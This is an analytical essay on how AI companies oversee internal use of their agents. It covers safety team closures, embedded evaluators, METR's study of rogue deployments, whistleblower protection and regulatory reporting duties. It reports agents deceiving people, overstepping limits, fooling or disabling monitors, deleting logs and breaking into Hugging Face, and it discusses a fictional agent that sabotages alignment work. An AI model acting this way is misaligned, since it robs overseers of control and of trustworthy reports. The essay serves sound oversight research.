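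Some employees in other industries can refuse their employer. An airline captain, for example, can refuse to take off in an aircraft she thinks is unsafe. The law gives her final authority over the flight, the airline usually loses only one flight when she refuses, and captains at competing airlines have the same authority. Safety staff at an AI company could have a similar power to order short, limited stops, provided a rule protects them when they are wrong. An open-ended veto over the company's main model would need the backing of a board or a law, because the company would lose much more and its competitors could carry on.

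### OpenAI's safety teams since 2024

OpenAI has the best-documented record of closing and moving safety teams. Jan Leike co-led its Superalignment team, which the company dissolved in May 2024. When he left, he wrote that he had long disagreed with leadership about the company's core priorities. He said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Silicon UK's *Former OpenAI Executive Raises Safety Concerns*.

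That August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the number of staff working on artificial general intelligence (AGI) safety had fallen from about 30 to 16. AGI is AI that can do a wide range of human work by itself. Kokotajlo said people focused on AGI safety were "being increasingly marginalized". The count is his own, and staff may have left for other reasons.

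OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. The Decoder's *OpenAI disbands another team focused on advanced AGI safety readiness* quotes him as saying that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready". He also said it was hard to be impartial from inside an organisation, according to ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI*. Fortune (2024) reports that Brundage was not the first person at OpenAI to have trouble over research he wanted to publish, and that Altman had once rebuked a board member, Helen Toner, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company.

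In February 2026, OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team and moved the seven employees to other teams, Platformer reported in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. According to Dataconomy, OpenAI called this routine restructuring and said the employees would do similar work in their new roles. Platformer says the team's purpose was to promote OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, though some reports describe the team as Superalignment's successor.

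None of these three teams is known to have had a veto over internal use, so closing them probably did not remove one. But the closures show the remaining staff that leadership can dissolve a safety team when it chooses.

OpenAI reorganised its safety teams in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, whose work included tests for dangerous capabilities, left the company, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis. The safety teams began reporting to Mia Glaese, in a new post as vice-president of research and safety.

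In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The newspaper said OpenAI had described the change as streamlining before its stock-market listing. On 18 August, OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

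The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because in both, different people are responsible for different dangers. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for its earlier story and said it understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed the team. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) first treated the closure as fact and later added OpenAI's denial. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report at the time of that update.

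Constantin concluded in the original article that no single team now had the whole picture. That would be a loss, because a model that is fairly good at both hacking and research may be more dangerous than either result suggests. Somebody has to look at the results together. Without a head of preparedness, this presumably falls to Jain, who has many other duties, or to the Safety Advisory Group.

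An objection to a research agent would now go from the self-improvement lead to Jain, then to Glaese, and presumably to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, before reaching Altman. Glaese, Chen and Altman are also responsible for research progress.

The safety leaders' departures themselves are weaker evidence. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that the chief revenue officer and a long-serving chief operating officer left in the same period, and attributes the changes mainly to strategy. When other executives are leaving too, the loss of several safety leaders doesn't show that a company is removing its critics.

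Less is public about the other companies. Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to generative AI products. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that people there constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He did not describe managers rejecting any safety recommendation. No similar team closure at Google DeepMind appears to have become public.

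### Should safety staff work inside research teams?

Chen told staff that the July change would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Holmes had already raised this idea in 2024, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, after OpenAI moved the Superalignment researchers into its research arm.

A safety researcher who works beside the people training a model can influence it while it is still easy to change, for example by fixing a flawed training task before the model learns from it. A separate unit that doesn't see the model until a version is finished can only approve it, delay it or ask for limits on its use. Colleagues may also be more willing to tell a teammate than an inspector about an embarrassing fault.

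Critics reply that a safety team inside research has less independence, and so less power to delay or block a product. An embedded researcher may have spent six months helping to build the model she is now supposed to judge. Her friends may want to use it, and her manager may have promised it by a certain date.

Both sides are probably right about different jobs. Working inside research helps people make models safer, but those who decide whether a model is safe enough need some distance from research. A company could embed its alignment researchers and still have a separate group write the final assessment, with its own budget and a way to reach the board. OpenAI's published reporting line doesn't provide this distance, though it may exist in practice.

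Events since July are inconclusive. OpenAI tightened its monitoring and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the merger, which counts slightly in the merger's favour, although the attack on Hugging Face could explain both decisions. Sharing responsibility among safety, security and research teams may have caused the confusion that delayed the shutdown of a training run in September.

Counting formal objections would not help much to show whether integration works or silences people, because objections should become rarer in both cases. If integration works, staff should find more faults before colleagues get a model, and internal use should produce fewer serious incidents. If people have stopped speaking up, incidents will continue, and testers' original notes will contain warnings missing from the final reports.

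The most useful record would cover the cases where the safety lead wanted to delay a model and the research lead did not. If the model was delayed in 8 of 20 such cases before the merger and 15 of 20 after it, Chen's argument would look strong, provided the cases were similarly important.

### A suspicious research agent in AI 2027

Kokotajlo later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. It works through in detail a hard case in which a safety team has ambiguous evidence against the company's best research agent while a rival is close behind. Because the scenario is fiction, it can't show what a real company would do.

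In September 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. An older model, Agent-3, finds that Agent-4 does better at some alignment tasks with random noise added, as if it had been putting some effort into sabotaging them. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity suggest that it thinks about deception and AI takeover even when its work doesn't call for it, but the probes also raise false alarms. Further experiments show that OpenBrain's methods could not reliably detect a scheming model, but they don't prove that Agent-4 is scheming.

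In the fictional scenario "AI 2027", OpenBrain's safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent system. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial and DeepCent, a Chinese rival, is two months behind. A whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the New York Times. The government then sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, and the worried researchers ask it to stop all internal use of Agent-4. The chief executive instead suggests extra safety training and better monitoring, with work continuing at almost full speed. In one ending OpenBrain keeps racing, and in the other it slows down and shuts Agent-4 off.

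Having the safety team report to the board would probably change little here. It would prevent research managers from softening the team's findings, but in the story those findings already reach the leaders and the committee. Both hesitate because they are worried about DeepCent, and a board would be too.

Reversing the burden of proof would make more difference. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 unless someone shows that it is misaligned. A company could instead agree, before anyone has a stake in a particular model, to suspend any agent that shows certain warning signs until someone explains them.

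Some invented numbers show why inconclusive evidence may be enough for a suspension. Suppose that OpenBrain's staff begin with a 20% chance that Agent-4 is working against them, which is odds of 1 to 4. The noise result and the probe alarms are each three times as likely if it is. If the two signs are independent, the odds become

(1/4) × 3 × 3 = 9/4,

or a probability of about 69%. If both signs might come from the same harmless quirk, so that the second adds nothing, the probability is 43%. Now suppose that leaving a hostile agent running is 20 times as bad as suspending a harmless one. A suspension is then worthwhile at any probability above 1/21, or about 5%.

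OpenBrain's executives would dispute the factor of 20, because they think a needless suspension could give China control of the future. A time limit on the suspension partly answers this objection. In the scenario's figures for August, AI speeds up OpenBrain's research 25-fold and DeepCent's tenfold. At those rates, DeepCent would need about five months to match OpenBrain's last two months of research, so a two-week suspension would leave most of the lead intact. This assumes that DeepCent doesn't steal the model or speed up its own research.

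A company has less time to pause when its rivals are closer behind. A sequel, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives OpenBrain two strong competitors that are only one month behind. In that scenario, a rule that bound all three companies would help a safety team more than any change inside one of them.

Two weeks might also be too short to explain the warning signs. If the suspension simply expired, OpenBrain could resume using Agent-4 without an explanation, so the rule would have to keep Agent-4 out of use until someone other than the research managers accepted one. The rule would also have to apply early, because by the time the safety team objects, Agent-4 is running OpenBrain's cybersecurity and its human colleagues depend on it for much of their daily work. An earlier ban on letting an agent guard the systems that monitor it would have made the suspension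 much easier to carry out.

### Internal audit

Many large companies have an internal audit team that checks whether managers follow the rules and reports its findings to the board. At an AI company, such a team could find out what happens to safety objections. The December 2025 paper *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* compares ways to set one up.

Auditors could examine the models, the systems around them (such as logs and access controls), or the company's governance (who makes decisions and who can override them). Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce experts and go out of date fastest. Governance audits cost the least, stay valid longest, and are the most relevant to safety staff's independence. For example, an auditor could review every recommendation from the past year to delay a model, compare it with the testers'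 notes, and trace who rejected it and why.

A company can have sound written policies while its technical controls fail. The paper cites Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had documented risk-management procedures but left known software flaws unrepaired before its 2017 data breach. Auditors therefore need interviews and incident records as well as policies, and for some questions they need system logs or access to the model. The paper suggests limiting the security risk of this access with secure rooms, time limits and monitoring of the auditors' sessions.

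Auditors employed by the company know its systems and can work without sending secrets outside, but the public may doubt their independence. An outside firm appears more independent, though it may understand the technology less well and hope to sell the company other services. The paper favors an employee as chief audit executive, with outside specialists for particular audits. Someone who moves from a safety team to the audit team should wait before auditing controls they helped design.

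Annual audits are standard in other industries, but at an AI company their findings could be out of date within months. Auditing the riskiest areas every quarter would keep the findings more current, but would take safety staff away from their work more often. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, which is at least as long as Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview before the company announced it.

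Internal audit is too slow to decide whether staff may use a particular model this week. Auditors could still tell directors, for example, that managers had rejected nine of the last ten recommendations to delay a model, but directors would have to be willing to act on that.

### Reporting a breach

An employee who thinks the company has broken its safety policy needs to be able to tell someone who was not involved. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised staff an anonymous way to report possible breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer. It also promised a route to the board for reports about that officer, who might otherwise have judged complaints against themselves.

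California's SB 53, a frontier AI law in force since January 2026, also protects some employees. Frontier developers may not use contracts to stop these employees from reporting certain dangers, or retaliate against them for doing so. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company who have authority over the employee or can investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. The employee does not need proof, which would matter to a safety team with evidence like that against Agent-4.

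Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must update the person who made a report every month and share reports with officers and directors at least every quarter, leaving out any officer or director the report accuses.

The law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so an employee could report a company for skipping a review required by its framework. The employee would have weaker grounds for a report if the review were only a practice, as Anthropic's 24-hour review was. Putting a rule in the published framework therefore gives safety staff some protection, even if their power stays the same.

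SB 53's protection is narrow. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That includes most safety staff but probably not a product engineer who happens to see an agent delete its logs. California's general whistleblower law would protect the engineer for reporting a suspected crime or breach of regulations, but an agent may be dangerous without causing either. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Many reckless acts by agents would fall short of that. The law also does not protect leaking to a newspaper, as happens in *AI 2027*.

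A protected report also doesn't stop staff from using the model while the company or the attorney general investigates, and directors may not hear about the report for three months. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain makes a year of algorithmic progress every week by September 2027, so a quarterly report could reach its directors after 13 years' worth of progress.

An employee who sues under SB 53 must show that her report contributed to the way the company treated her. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated her the same way without the report. That is difficult if it dismissed one analyst a week after she complained, but easier if it closed her whole team in a reorganisation it had planned for months.

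## Outside assessors and legal duties to report

Outsiders may give some leverage to safety staff who cannot refuse their employer. An assessor who reads a team's findings can publish what managers would rather leave out, and a law can require a company to tell a regulator how it uses its own models. In 2026, four companies let METR examine their internal agents, two promised evaluators employee-like access, and California's reporting duties on internal use took effect.

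### METR's study of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the broadest outside study of internal agents so far. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs without anyone's knowledge or permission, and how well such a deployment could survive the company's attempts to end it.

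Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models at the time, with their raw chains of thought. The companies also supplied non-public information about what these models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast capabilities were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which of their secrets could be made public, METR wrote a joint report and released it on 19 May. The study covered 16 February to 16 March, a period that includes the day Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to its staff.

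METR studied each company as a whole and designed the process to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a company was about to release anything. Periodic studies suit internal deployment because they can cover a model that the company never releases or one that changes every week. They can't replace a review before staff start using a model, since staff may get a new one the day after a study ends.

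METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. On means, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They did much worse at strategic judgment, stealth and predicting an opponent's moves, all of which a lasting rogue deployment would probably need. METR drew on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges (one was to hack METR's own systems) and the companies' accounts of their agents' work.

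To assess agents' motives, METR collected incidents from system cards, private company reports and its own tests. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

On opportunity, monitors that read the most advanced models' reasoning were likely to work, because these models still had to reason in words to do hard tasks. The companies' monitoring had caught many harmful actions, but its quality varied and an agent could disable or fool it. A METR researcher who tested Anthropic's monitoring from inside the company found strengths and weaknesses.

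METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

The reassuring half of this conclusion depends on the company's staff starting the investigation and getting the shutdown treated as urgent. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face less than two months after METR published. In June, the agents did not have to survive an active investigation, because on-call staff saw no reason to stop their test.

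### The limits METR listed

METR's agreements gave the companies no right to approve the public report, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But METR also says it did not design the pilot to hold companies robustly to account.

Any company could leave without public notice until it had approved the use of its non-public information. The four named companies stayed, but readers cannot tell whether another company started and then left. A company with alarming results would have had the most reason to leave, so the published sample may look somewhat better than the industry as a whole.

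Companies could also redact or anonymise their information. METR disclosed a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It removed some interesting supporting details without saying where. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments.

METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with the companies. It objected to redactions only when it had a fairly strong reason. It sometimes dropped unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the overall assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

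METR stands by its conclusions, and these limits probably removed detail without reversing the main finding. But the missing comparisons are a loss for safety staff, because a monitoring team could more easily get funding for wider coverage if it could show executives that a rival already monitored twice as much.

METR tentatively planned a similar study for late 2026. It has since begun separate work inside Anthropic and agreed to do more at OpenAI, but it does not appear to have published a second study by late November. A second study would be especially useful for Google and Meta, because much less is public about how they supervise their internal agents.

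### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, quotes him as saying that they could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts".

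Anthropic committed to giving evaluators employee-like access without waiting for its rivals. Altman soon said that OpenAI would also give them such access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

The proposal does not let evaluators block anything. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks, but those supervisors work for a body with legal powers over the bank. Embedded evaluators can only report problems and hope that publicity or embarrassment makes the company fix them. Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

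On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work inside the company. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space, and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information, or model architecture. Clubic adds that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

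Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work with its competitors, though it may share some details if an assessment requires them. For similar reasons, METR keeps the team's work separate from its other projects, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on something else cannot see that work.

METR may publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories that the two agreed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what the company removed. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, so Anthropic seems to have accepted less control than it sought.

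Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

- In the first, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at this level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public.
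- In the third, where METR is, they have employee-like access and publication rights similar to those in the second.

METR's assessment of research speed, published in November, is an early sign of how much evidence redactions can remove. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was still able to disclose this and publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

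If Anthropic keeps to the narrow categories it described in October, later reports should omit less, though perhaps not much less about automated research. Evidence of how much AI speeds up research consists largely of details about training and computing power, which Anthropic treats as commercially sensitive.

### How evaluators could help safety staff

Outside reviewers can make it harder for managers to soften a safety team's findings. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report, it received the full text, interviewed key employees, and read an unredacted draft of the criticism by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, drew on a draft internal review, five passages missing from the public version, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

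With the same access in the Heron example, METR would have read the testers' note about the three deleted logs even if the board's copy mentioned only "minor logging errors". A manager who wanted to hide the finding would have to mislead METR too, and would need more people's help to do so.

Evaluators would be less useful to the analyst who saw an agent copy a password on a Saturday night. An embedded evaluator might see the same alert and agree with her, but could not cancel the password either. The evaluator's report might come out weeks later, but it could still show whether there had been earlier cases and what the company had done about them.

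METR could also find out how often safety staff asked for a pause and how often managers refused, since checking whether a company follows its safety practices is part of the job Amodei described. Employees would have to feel free to answer. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that companies allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish on time, and disclose the limits on access.

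In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, writing in her own name and not for METR, worries that talk of verifying and auditing is premature. Accountants can audit a company because they broadly agree on how to measure revenue and debt. There is no agreed method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standardised claims about it that an auditor could test. Cotra therefore thinks the evidence should be public, so that others can dispute how to interpret it.

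Her argument applies much more strongly to general claims that a model is safe than to claims about what a company did. An evaluator doesn't need a theory of misalignment to establish whether a company held the pre-use review it promised, whether the testers recommended delay, and who overruled them. These factual checks may be the most useful part of the arrangement for safety staff.

### Who pays the evaluators

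An evaluator who depends on the company may hesitate to criticise it, as an employee might. Anthropic says evaluators should be independent, which includes holding no shares in the company. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it model access and free usage. This makes it less dependent on them than a paid contractor would be, but a company could still end the access its work depends on.

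In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the large consulting firm Accenture, would test models and their safeguards and assess alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

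Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture does not meet that standard. It may still be good at finding faults in models, but it would be a poor choice to judge whether Anthropic's executives had ignored their safety staff.

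### OpenAI's agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, two months after Altman's promise. thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the first assessments focus on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use, but that the assessors' access is much narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

Apollo Research has the broadest task. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The third claim covers the period that tests before public release usually miss. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding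 is unfavourable.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, a narrower task than METR had proposed. It also has a preliminary agreement to assess OpenAI's monitors. Transluce, which studies AI systems and their tests, has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. It cannot tell the public about results for models used only internally. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training.

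thezvi welcomes the work but argues that it falls short of what Altman promised. The engagements are short, assessors do not have access to Slack, and there are limits on whom they can talk to. None of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which Amodei had listed first among an embedded evaluator's duties. A later phase could be broader, and both METR and Transluce are discussing further work.

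Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours. But if an analyst said that her manager had refused to stop a dangerous run, and no document recorded the refusal, OpenAI could keep her account out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could then say only that OpenAI had declined and how that limited Apollo's conclusions.

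Safety staff may also worry about what happens to them if they talk. thezvi reports that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The stated reason was some form of inappropriate information sharing in an outside safety collaboration, and the justification remains disputed or unclear. All three researchers regard the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why the auditors had to, given that promise.

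Even if OpenAI had good reason to fire them, other employees may become more cautious with assessors. California's whistleblower protection might not help, because it does not cover reports to outside assessors such as METR and Apollo.

### What companies must tell regulators

Embedded evaluators are there because the companies invited them. Companies can't withdraw from their legal duties, but those duties require them to share far less information. Kwon and Casper analysed the American and European rules as they stood in January 2026.

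California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act treat internal use in nearly the same way. SB 53 is already in force. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists Illinois's SB 315 with these two as transparency bills that Anthropic supported.

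In California and New York, a large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. It must review these assessments when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally", and send regulators a confidential summary of them every quarter. It must also report critical safety incidents and note whether they involved internal use.

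The European Union's AI Act applies to a system that a company puts into service "for own use". Kwon and Casper, following Pistillo, take this to include internal deployment within the EU, though the Act does not mention internal deployment by name. The Act's narrow exemption for scientific research might cover a model built only for interpretability experiments, but probably not one that helps to build the next commercial product.

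Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release. They must repeat the assessment if the model's capabilities change materially, for example because it gets new tools.

| Rules | What the company must report | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments for internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every quarter |
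| | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same kind of summaries | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Every quarter |
| | Critical safety incidents | The same office | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
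| | A statement that identifies the developer | The same office | Before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, then every two years |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A general safety framework, and a detailed report on each model placed on the market | European AI Office | Model reports when a model goes on the market, with updates after material changes |
| | Serious incidents, even if the company never releases the model | European AI Office | Throughout the model's life |

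A company that operates in all three places could face three sets of paperwork about the same model. Maheshwari and colleagues propose replacing them with one standard report that would set out the safeguards, the remaining risks and a fixed list of indicators. The report could generally focus on the company's most capable or riskiest internal model. The company would share indicators of insider threats mainly with regulators, in confidence, because publishing them could help a malicious employee.

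### Three gaps

Kwon and Casper identify three weaknesses in these rules, the first of which is scope. Neither California nor New York defines "extensively", so a company could give a model to 200 engineers for a month and call it a trial. Both states also require public transparency reports only when a model is released outside the company, so the public may learn nothing specific about a model used only internally.

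The European rules are also ambiguous about internal models. A company must submit its detailed model report when it places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper write that if a model is used only internally, regulators would mainly see the general framework. But they also point to a recital of the Act that treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. On that reading, an internal agent would seem to need a full report. Neither reading has been tested, and a company could argue for the one that requires less work.

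The second weakness is timing. Suppose a company sends its summaries every 91 days and its launches are unrelated to those dates. If staff use a model for 42 days before the company announces it, as with Mythos Preview, the chance that a reporting date falls within that period is 42/91, or 46%. The first summary to cover the model would therefore probably arrive after the announcement.

Between reports, the company decides which changes are significant enough to report. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that passes an assessment in January, then gets new training, new tools and new links to other systems every day in February. By March it may be much more dangerous, but the company may never have had to report a change because each one was small. A rule based on the total change since the last assessed version would catch this better than one that judged each change alone.

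The third weakness is that regulators can't easily check what companies tell them. Quarterly summaries do not include the test data behind them, and neither state's law provides an independent way to verify them. Under New York's registration rule, officials learn which companies to watch but not which models those companies use.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would give the Department of Energy strong powers to demand code, training data and model weights. But the department could use them only if it knew that a company had a relevant system. The bill's main penalty is a ban on deployment, which it defines as giving people outside the company access, so a company that kept its model internal could ignore the ban.

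Incident reports can tell officials about problems they would not have known to ask about, but they come late. OpenAI's staff saw agents reach the internet weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Those early sightings probably fell below the legal threshold for an incident, in which case no report was due until the damage had happened. By then, Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack.

### Can a regulator stop internal use?

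None of the state provisions that Kwon and Casper describe lets a regulator halt internal use or gives safety staff the authority to veto or stop it. In California, a company could make a safety team's veto legally binding by writing it into its published framework. But the company could later remove the veto and publish the revised framework within 30 days of the change.

The European Commission has more formal power. Article 93 of the AI Act lets it ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses. Restriction, withdrawal and recall fit a model on sale better than one that only employees use. A request to reduce the risk could perhaps require limits on internal agents, but the Commission would first need to learn of the danger.

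According to The Decoder, Amodei argued in June 2026 that transparency laws like those in California, New York and Illinois were no longer enough. He called for qualified outsiders to test models for four kinds of danger, including loss of control and automated research, and for an agency able to block or withdraw a model that posed unacceptable risk. He compared this to aircraft, which must pass inspection before delivery. A similar inspection of models before sale would not cover their use inside the company.

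Amodei's later proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), deals with internal use more directly. It lists five principles for legislation, including mandatory embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Such a speed limit would have to restrict what a company does with its own models.

Kwon and Casper suggest giving a regulator another form of leverage, the power to bar a company from releasing models until it complies with the rules on internal use. Officials can see a public release, so this penalty would be much easier to enforce than a direct order about an internal agent. It would not deter a company that earned more from using a model than from selling it.

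They also describe laws that could apply according to what a system does, such as whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. These criteria match the danger well, but applying them depends on the company's own description of the system. A threshold based on the total computing power used to run a model would be easier to check, but it could miss an agent that had write access to training code and ran for only an hour.

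### The case against wider duties

Reporting takes money and expert time. California and New York exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from their laws' main duties, though Lawfare notes that startups dispute whether such exemptions spare them higher compliance costs. If good reports require ten specialists who each cost $1 million a year, the expense would be 2% of revenue for a company just above the threshold and 0.02% for one with $50 billion in revenue.

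For the largest companies, reporting is a burden mainly because it takes up specialists' time, since the money matters little to them. The people best able to write about a model's dangers are also the ones who should be testing it, and a company with a 24-hour review has no time to fill in forms for three regulators. This is a good argument for the single report that Maheshwari and colleagues propose, and for reusing the testers' notes. It is a weaker argument against reporting at all, because a team that has done the tests should already have most of the answers.

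Broad reporting duties could also burden harmless research. A company constantly tries out small changes to its models, and the same session can be both an experiment and useful work. If every change required a new report, researchers might avoid changes that would make a model safer. Kwon and Casper acknowledge this difficulty but warn that a broad exemption for research would be easy to exploit.

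Companies also have legitimate secrets. A detailed account of how a model learned to do research could help a competitor build one, which would speed up the race and leave safety staff less time. Regulators could keep the information confidential, as they do with banks, nuclear plants and drug trials. American nuclear plants have resident government inspectors with access to live monitoring data, and drug companies submit trial protocols before testing begins. An AI regulator would need secure offices and skilled staff to do something similar.

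Outside assessors who hold these secrets may also lose them to attackers. METR (2026) disclosed in August two security incidents from that year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used a large amount of credit. In May, other attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by accident. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

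A government office that collected reports from every frontier company would be a more attractive target for thieves than METR. Officials could reduce the risk by collecting less, as California and New York already do with quarterly summaries, but a summary with too little detail to help a thief is also hard for a regulator to check. Inspectors could instead read the underlying records on the company's own computers and take away only their conclusions, much as METR's team now does at Anthropic. This would make the records no easier to steal, and the regulator would not have to rely on the company's summary.
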